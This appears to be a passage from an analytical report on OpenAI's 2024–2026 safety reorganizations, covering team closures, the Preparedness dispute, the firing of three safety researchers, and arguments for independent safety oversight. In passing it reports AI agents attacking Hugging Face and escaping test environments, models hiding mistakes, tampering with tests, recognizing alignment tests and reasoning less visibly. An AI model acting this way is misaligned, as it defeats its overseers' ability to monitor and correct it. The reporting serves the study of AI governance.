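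A tax on automated labour raises the kind of question that Brundage had wanted to study. He asked what a "robot tax" would do exactly, and how it would compare with a tax on computing power or on the value that AI adds. The taxable labour is also hard to define. If an accountant uses AI to take on three times as many clients, the government has to decide whether the software replaced two accountants or made one more productive.

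The paper also served OpenAI's interests. In *OpenAI*, the economics newsletter Faster, Please! argued that the paper had a public relations function, because AI companies' promises of abundance had failed to calm public anxiety. A wealth fund may still be a good idea, but readers have a reason to look for independent analysis, which Brundage had wanted more of.

OpenAI has also created a platform for essays about a future with AGI. In one essay, *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski ask whether AI will increase red tape in companies and widen differences in pay. Both work at OpenAI, but they state that the views are their own. This may have left them freer to speculate, but it also means that the essay can't show what OpenAI thinks governments should do, or who at the company is responsible for deciding.

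The conflict of interest is most serious over regulation. Brundage thought a world ready for AGI would have governments that could regulate OpenAI. Obsolete noted that the company had supported regulation in general for years but formally opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed the month before Brundage left. OpenAI may have had good objections to that bill, but a company can't be the main judge of whether the rules for its own conduct are strict enough.

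OpenAI has not dropped the problem of the world's readiness for AGI, as it has produced a lot of work on it. But the problem has no clear owner and is not known to have been reassigned. The independent research that Brundage wanted to do has moved outside the company, while OpenAI continues to publish its own policy proposals. He would probably not object to that division, since he thought some policy research was better done outside a company but wanted people inside to argue for good policies.

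### Independence and access

Brundage knew he would lose access to some information by leaving. He didn't expect this to matter much, because in 2024 he saw no large gap between what AI companies had in their laboratories and what the public could use. That was reasonable then, but it is much less safe to assume now. In autumn 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. An outside researcher can't study such a model without the company's permission.

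OpenAI offered to support Brundage's new work with money, credits for using its models and early access to new ones. It assured him that it would not review his work before publication. He appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept it when he left, because accepting could weaken his independence or make other people doubt it. Refusing the early access, however, might make him slower to notice what was changing.

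METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models. It has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement, because anyone can download those models. To assess OpenAI's unreleased systems, however, METR still depends on the company's goodwill.

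OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cited. Goodfire reportedly refused. Goodfire can publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent check.

Cunningham's move had drawbacks too. At OpenAI he helped study how people used ChatGPT, which is far easier with access to the company's data. At METR he no longer has to worry about becoming part of OpenAI's advocacy, but he has presumably lost that access. The economists who stayed can still use the data, but their employer decides what to publish.

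## OpenAI's further reorganizations in 2026

In 2024 OpenAI passed some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness to other teams, so the future of that work depended on those teams. In 2026 the company closed one of them, put its safety staff under a research executive, and denied a report that it had broken up its catastrophic-risk team. It also dismissed three safety researchers.

### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

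Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Josh Achiam, on 25 September 2024. When Brundage left a month later, he said some of AGI Readiness's projects would move to this team. By February 2026, after about 16 months, OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

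The mission alignment team's name made it easy to mistake for the group that did OpenAI's technical alignment research, and some news outlets did. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Platformer, which broke the story, described the team's job as promoting the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Mia Glaese, Boaz Barak and others had been leading the technical research since August 2024, and there is no sign that closing Achiam's team affected that research.

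Panda also called this the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, after Superalignment. That count leaves out AGI Readiness.

A stronger version of the mistake was still circulating in July, when Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, wrote that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when he lost his team. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version has the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject them. Achiam may have had some informal influence over releases, but the Framework gave the formal role to others.

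The closure matters more for AGI Readiness, because some of Brundage's unnamed projects had presumably been reassigned twice. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganization and didn't say where the seven employees had gone.

Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. He planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company, to study how the world would change in response to AI and AGI. He described the work as "seeing around corners to figure out what can go wrong" and giving scientists and policymakers ideas for dealing with problems early. According to 莊's report on a Taiwanese financial news site, *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*, he also worked with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, on government regulation.

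This was close to what Brundage had called the world's readiness, so for a few months Achiam was publicly responsible for that subject. He had only one known collaborator, and it was unclear whether he would build a new team.

Achiam held the post for less than six months. He told colleagues on 7 July that he was leaving, according to Sina, a Chinese news site citing Wired and other outlets. His last day was to be 24 July. He gave no particular reason, but said he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and that people could also work towards safe AGI outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI had not named a successor when he announced his departure.

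Brundage's team gave some of its projects to Achiam's team. Achiam later took up a similar subject almost alone, and then he left too. No single decision looks like a decision to drop the work. Since July it has been even harder to tell whose job it is to think about whether the world is ready.

### Safety teams move under research

The same week, Wired reported a larger change. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Glaese took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would do his job until OpenAI found a permanent replacement.

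Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024. His work included model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules.

The merger brought some continuity to alignment research. Glaese, who had helped lead it since 2024, was still there and had more authority, which is rare among the people who inherited work from the closed teams. Pamela Mishkin, who had led AGI Readiness's economists, was describing herself as a former employee by October 2026. Andrea Vallone, who had studied how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, left at the end of 2025 for Jan Leike's team at Anthropic, according to 莊.

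Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. Combining safety and research can help because researchers who train a model may hear about a safety problem while they can still change the training, and safety staff may find it easier to get data and compute.

Putting safety and research under one vice president also changes who settles disagreements between them. Suppose a safety test shows, two days before a big training run, that the current model hides its mistakes. With separate heads, the head of safety can ask the chief executive to delay the run. With a shared vice president, she decides first, and if she lets the run go ahead, people above her may never hear that anyone objected. The decision then depends largely on her judgement and on how her bosses measure her success.

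The new structure had an immediate test, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI (2023) announced the team in an October 2023 update for Britain's AI safety summit. Preparedness started a few months after Superalignment and continued for at least two years after that team was disbanded.

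OpenAI set out the team's duties in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The team would study particular dangers and write reports that summarized the latest evidence and recommended changes, so that the company could plan ahead. It would also collect proposals from Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research, manage safety drills, and help arrange outside audits.

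In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team*, based on that report, that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work by subject, with one person responsible for biological risks and another for cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

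OpenAI denied the central claim the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" but did not mention the interim title she had received in July. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

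| Point | Financial Times, as Constantin relayed it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses each danger | Senior staff, divided by subject | Research leaders, divided by subject |
| Whether a Preparedness team still exists | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | Yes |
| Who oversees all the subjects | No single team has the whole picture | Saachi Jain |

The two sides agree on how responsibility was divided, and their remaining disagreement may partly be about what counts as a team. An executive might call three specialists in different departments a team because they all report to her, while a former member who used to sit with them might say the team was gone. It would help to know whether Preparedness still has its own head, budget and staff. The spokesperson didn't name anyone who led Preparedness as a whole, but that is weak evidence that nobody did.

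The dispute is more confusing because OpenAI had already divided Preparedness's work among several teams by April 2025. OpenAI may have rebuilt the team afterwards, or the team it reportedly disbanded in 2026 may already have been much smaller than it was in 2023.

The arrangement suits some of the 2023 duties better than others. A cybersecurity specialist is the obvious person to test whether a model can break into a server. But safety drills, reports on the whole range of dangers, and risks that come from two abilities together don't belong to any one subject. Suppose the cyber lead finds that a model can escape its test environment, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can run training experiments unaided. A model that could escape and then improve itself would be more dangerous than either lead's report suggests. Jain is well placed to notice this because both leads report to her,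 but she also runs the rest of the safety organization.

The team's rules survived. In May, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. On 18 August, the day OpenAI denied disbanding the team, it was using the Framework to decide how to handle Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI also planned to revise the Framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

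A named executive at OpenAI is therefore responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and the work has produced visible results. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI reassigned the work, while OpenAI says it never left the team. Either way, the work has continued, whereas outsiders cannot confirm that most of AGI Readiness's projects have.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a widely read 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and Wang was a co-author. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, syndicated in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

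That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and said OpenAI had given him permission to speak to Greenblatt.

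On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, the company dismissed all three in separate meetings.

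The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. They have described what it told them in person.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher recalls hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
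| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He had never shared confidential information |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

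OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own account, but it didn't say what the breach was.

The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. This is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. OpenAI has also been vague about Wang. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account, which suggests that it objected to something she did with the account.

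Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI dismissed him was that he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the three researchers had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. All three deny leaking to The Information, and Greenblatt denies being its source.

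Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this kind of conversation, and a company that suspects a leak has reason to worry about messages that delete themselves. Disappearing messages may be ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, as Korbak said, but that doesn't mean OpenAI allowed them. Still, OpenAI might have been more forgiving towards employees who had caused its leaders less trouble. If the messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether there was a leak.

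Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, wrote that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons it could not easily publish. He contrasted the case with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for in 2024, and the explanation made the company look worse. If that is right, OpenAI may have learned to explain less, but that would not show whether the October dismissals were fair.

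Since July, Glaese has been both a research executive and a safety executive, and her part in the earlier disagreements shows how the two roles can conflict. OpenAI said that during the Hugging Face investigation she had wanted to make sure outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Korbak had argued internally that METR would get too little access. A research executive can reasonably want to protect trade secrets, but a safety executive also has good reason to let investigators see what they need.

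#### The researchers' letter

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, as listed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to make sure people could still monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

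They also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and that employees were now unsure where they stood, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR signed a new agreement with the company in November. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outsiders. The November rules for Apollo Research are fairly clear, though strict.

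It is less clear who has taken over Balesni's work with other companies. OpenAI says it still invests heavily in keeping models monitorable, and its publications support that. But an agreement among competitors to avoid a profitable design also needs a person whom the other companies know and trust, and OpenAI does not appear to have named one.

### The review structure in November

By mid-November OpenAI was describing a review process that covered a model from training to release in three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated environments without live internet access. In the second stage, employees use it for practical work, and in the third it becomes available outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

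This covers a gap in the older rules. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework mainly governed release, and it required safeguards during development only when a model reached Critical, the highest level. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, long before OpenAI would have had to decide whether to release the models involved.

Safety cases are supposed to provide the evidence for these reviews. In September OpenAI proposed that they cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and how the company investigates misaligned behaviour. A safety case for a training run might explain why the model can't reach the internet, who watches the alerts at night, and what staff learned the last time a model escaped.

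OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration in September. By November, its researchers had to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Either the company made quick progress in six weeks, or it now uses the term for less rigorous documents than it had in mind in September. The second seems more likely, though writing even a modest safety case means somebody has to explain why a job is safe before it starts. It isn't clear who approves the safety cases.

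Two committees oversee the reviews, and both have lasted longer than Superalignment and AGI Readiness did. OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, which draws on staff from across the company, in December 2023. OpenAI (2025) described the group's job as judging levels of risk and possible safeguards, then advising the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of board members, oversees major releases. It dates from May 2024, the month OpenAI closed Superalignment.

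A committee may last longer than a team because it costs little and doesn't compete for compute, but it can't do the same work. The Advisory Group can reject a weak argument that a model is safe, but it needs someone else to run the experiments that would strengthen the argument.

In November, OpenAI described the Advisory Group's role in oddly vague terms. It wrote that the company's decisions on whether a model's protections are good enough "may be reviewed" with the group. Read literally, this would let a model move from training to internal use without the group seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have meant only that routine cases don't need a meeting, which would be sensible if it had also said which cases do.

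The Safety and Security Committee is more independent because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's change into a more commercial company, describes the committee's powers under the agreements that allowed the change. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company must consider only its mission when it makes decisions about safety and security, so its directors are not supposed to weigh sales lost to a delay against the danger. These terms could matter a great deal once OpenAI has public shareholders.

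The committee can still act only on dangers it knows about, and much of what it knows must come from the executives it oversees. The October letter was one of the few known cases of safety staff writing to it directly, and they had already left OpenAI. OpenAI's research leaders gave the public reply.

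## Whether such work needs a team of its own

Companies that break up a safety team usually say the work will do more good inside the teams that build the products. Microsoft told its ethics and society team this in 2022, and OpenAI said something similar when it closed Superalignment. Google and Meta have also spread their safety and responsibility staff across other teams. According to Axios, all these companies argued that the work should happen throughout the company rather than in a separate team.

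### The case for integration

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under a research executive. He argued in a statement to Wired, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also told staff that faster model training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

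Safety researchers need to run a model to study its flaws, and the newest models exist only inside the company, but researchers don't have to belong to the training team to get access. Superalignment was a separate team and still experimented on models from the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI now gives some outside assessors saved versions of models in training. A company could give a separate team the same access and enough compute to use it. Superalignment's members say they never got enough compute.

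A better reason for integration is that product and training teams make most of the important decisions, often long before a formal review. Suppose an engineer plans to reward a coding model when its code passes a set of tests. A safety researcher on her team can point out that the model may learn to tamper with the tests, and the engineer can change the plan that afternoon. If a reviewer notices the problem after the training run, fixing it could take weeks and delay a launch.

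Supporters of integration also say that a separate group is easy to ignore. Microsoft, for example, adopted neither of its team's proposals for protecting living artists. But moving specialists into product teams doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them, and one who loses an argument in a planning meeting may not even leave a written record. Microsoft could instead have kept the team separate and required product managers to respond to its proposals.

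### The case for a dedicated team

According to Axios, critics of these reorganizations argued that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a say in the company's decisions.

Their case depends partly on deadlines. Suppose a researcher on a product team has to fix a filter before Friday's release and also study whether people will be able to supervise the models of three years from now. She will sensibly put the release first this week, and probably next week too, and after a year she may not have started the study. Chen's faster release cycles make her more useful on the product team, but they also make this delay more likely.

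Someone also has to see how separate dangers combine, which was one of the issues in the dispute over Preparedness. That person needs time to read the specialists' work, and staff to follow up on any findings.

The last part of the case is that a reviewer shouldn't report to the person whose work is under review. The newsletter aidatumpoint objected to the July merger on roughly these grounds in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, since OpenAI's safety teams now report to Chen through Mia Glaese.

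A separate team can have the same problem. It has little independence if its leader reports to the head of research or if the head of research sets its budget.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026, days after he resigned.

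Robinson was on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and his complaint was about the company's culture rather than the lack of a safety team. He thought the culture began with unlimited optimism about solving problems as they came up, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson told NPR that this had worked well for chatbots but was not nearly careful enough for agents that act in the world (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)).

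He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In the NPR interview he gave the example of an airport mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box, a mistake that other safeguards should catch before it causes a disaster. He said that AI companies don't yet have such safeguards, and that governments could expect them to.

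Redundant checks work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses one dangerous fault in ten. If the checks are independent, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all rely on the same misleading test, all three could miss as many as one in ten. They can also fail together if one executive can overrule all three to meet a launch date.

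AI also has a difficulty that airports mostly don't. Robinson warned that the latest models may recognize an alignment test and behave well in order to pass it, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. A reactor pipe can't change how it behaves during an inspection, so several layers of testing may give less protection for an AI model than for a reactor, even if the company runs every test properly.

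This may be why Robinson asked for more than redundancy. He wanted companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone built significantly more capable systems. The second request is close to what OpenAI had asked Superalignment to do in 2023.

OpenAI replied that it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The company had shelved a version of Astra that same week after it failed internal safety tests, which is some evidence for OpenAI's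 reply.

These measures add layers, but OpenAI introduced or expanded several of them after its agents had attacked other organizations, which is the habit Robinson was criticizing. OpenAI's reply, as reported, also doesn't address whether the people who check a model are independent of those who want to launch it.

### Protected time

A dedicated team can provide protected time for work with no immediate deadline, a single owner for a problem, or the authority to stop a release. A company can provide any of these without the other two. Superalignment was supposed to have protected time and had two named owners, but it had no known authority over releases.

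The best evidence on protected time comes from interviews. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The practitioners described a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs between responsibility and performance, and incentives that discouraged the work. Their organizations often acted only under outside pressure.

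Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The workers' job was to bring AI ethics into product development, so their experience is a fairly direct test of integration. They struggled to get ethics prioritized in companies organized around product launches, and they found ethical improvements hard to express in the metrics their companies used to reward people.

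The problem with metrics would affect an embedded specialist particularly badly. An engineer who ships a feature can report how many people use it, but a specialist who persuades her colleagues to abandon a harmful one has no such figure to report. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

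Both studies support the worry about deadlines, but the researchers spoke to people who did this work and may have been more frustrated by the obstacles than their managers were. Neither study compared similar companies with and without dedicated teams. A central team might have had more time, but product managers might still have ignored it.

They also mostly concern the ethics of products, where harm may appear soon after launch. Research on supervising much more capable systems takes longer to pay off, so deadlines would presumably hurt it more, though the interviews didn't test this.

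### A single owner

Ali and colleagues also found that frequent reorganizations cut people off from the knowledge and relationships their work depended on. An embedded specialist may spend months winning a product manager's trust and then lose it when one of them changes teams. Closing a central team to embed its members is also a reorganization and can do the same damage.

Putting a named person in charge of a problem helps only if that person stays long enough to learn the job or hands it to someone who knows it. OpenAI had a lot of turnover in 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group the year before, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization.

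Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has proposed a way to divide responsibility without giving it all to one team. In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), he adapts a model that banks and other companies use:

1. The teams that build and sell a product manage the risks it creates.
2. Risk specialists advise those teams and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check whether the first two lines are working, and report to the board.

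Schuett argues that this could expose gaps in a company's coverage of risks. For example, the product team might assume that the policy office is considering the illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator, while the policy office assumes that the product team has considered her in its impact assessment. If someone has to write a name beside each risk in each line, the company will at least notice where a name is missing.

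Under this model a company needs both integration and separate teams, because the first line works inside the product groups and the other lines work outside them. However, Schuett argues from practice in other industries and did not test the model at an AI company. A company also can't use the model to assign an owner to a risk that nobody has thought to list, and finding such risks was a large part of the job of Microsoft's ethics and society team.

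### The authority to stop a release

Someone who is responsible for safety work and has plenty of time for it may still be unable to stop a dangerous product. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where participants stressed the need to be able to veto an AI system. They thought a company should ask whether a system was appropriate before asking how to make it fairer.

None of the three closed teams at Microsoft and OpenAI is known to have had a veto, so their closures are weak evidence of what happens when a company takes one away. NASA is a better source of evidence, because investigators have examined in detail how its safety staff lost their independence.

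The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the organizations whose work they were supposed to check. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one.

The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them. NASA had given safety a separate office at headquarters after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this office lacked direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, who still depended on the shuttle programme for their funding.

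The board described another weakness that supports Chen's position. Safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting, where the other side nearly always had more information and more people to analyse it. A veto is of little use to a team that can't tell when to use it, so an independent safety team at an AI company would need to run its own experiments on the newest models, which takes compute.

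The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control exceptions to safety requirements and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. After returning to flight, the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew.

That record is encouraging but weak evidence that independence made the flights safer. NASA also changed the foam and began inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit. The shuttle programme lost two crews in 135 flights, so even with no improvement, 22 flights in a row would be safe about 72% of the time. The investigators' account of how the safety system failed is more informative than the number of safe flights afterwards.

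The nuclear industry, Robinson's main comparison, had a similar debate after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident said the whole organization was responsible for safety, but still recommended that each nuclear power company have a separate safety group reporting to senior management.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett proposes something similar for AI. Internal auditors would report to the board and could give it a more accurate picture than executives do. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. Auditors don't normally stop a launch themselves, but the board can if it knows of a reason to. He acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that executives can gain influence over them, and that much depends on whether they are skilled enough to recognize a bad practice.

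The case for independence is strongest for people who review releases. It is much weaker for researchers who develop safer training methods, because they gain a lot from working closely with the people who train models and don't usually have to refuse anyone permission.

### What publication counts can tell

Counting the papers a company publishes before and after it closes a team might be a simpler test, because outsiders can do it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them into nine approaches. It identifies few or no papers on some subjects, including safety when many AI systems interact.

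Their count ends about two months after OpenAI closed Superalignment, which is too soon to measure the closure's effect. OpenAI published two of the team's papers during those two months, so a simple before-and-after comparison might make it look as if the closure had increased OpenAI's output.

The numbers are also small. Eighty papers from three companies over 31 months is about ten per company per year. A drop from ten papers one year to seven the next could easily be due to chance, or to one large project that took longer than expected. The yearly totals for each of the nine subjects would be smaller still.

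Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* and identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six universities. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. One of the research gaps they identified was copyright, which is closely related to the Microsoft team's warning about artists.

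This decline is hard to attribute to layoffs like Microsoft's, because the trend covers several companies and Microsoft's team mostly advised product groups rather than publishing papers. The companies may also have moved towards alignment because their models had become more capable, or because they wanted to publish less about the faults of products already on sale.

Even a clear fall in papers at one company would be hard to interpret. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former OpenAI researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Some of them might have left even if OpenAI had kept its Superalignment team, because they objected to the same priorities that Jan Leike did. A later fall in papers could then result from those priorities rather than from closing the team.

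Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't solve the problem. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI may publish one paper fewer and Anthropic one more, so the gap grows by two although the total amount of research hasn't changed. A more informative study would follow individual researchers and compare the closed team's subjects with other safety subjects at the same company. It would still miss work the company decided not to publish.
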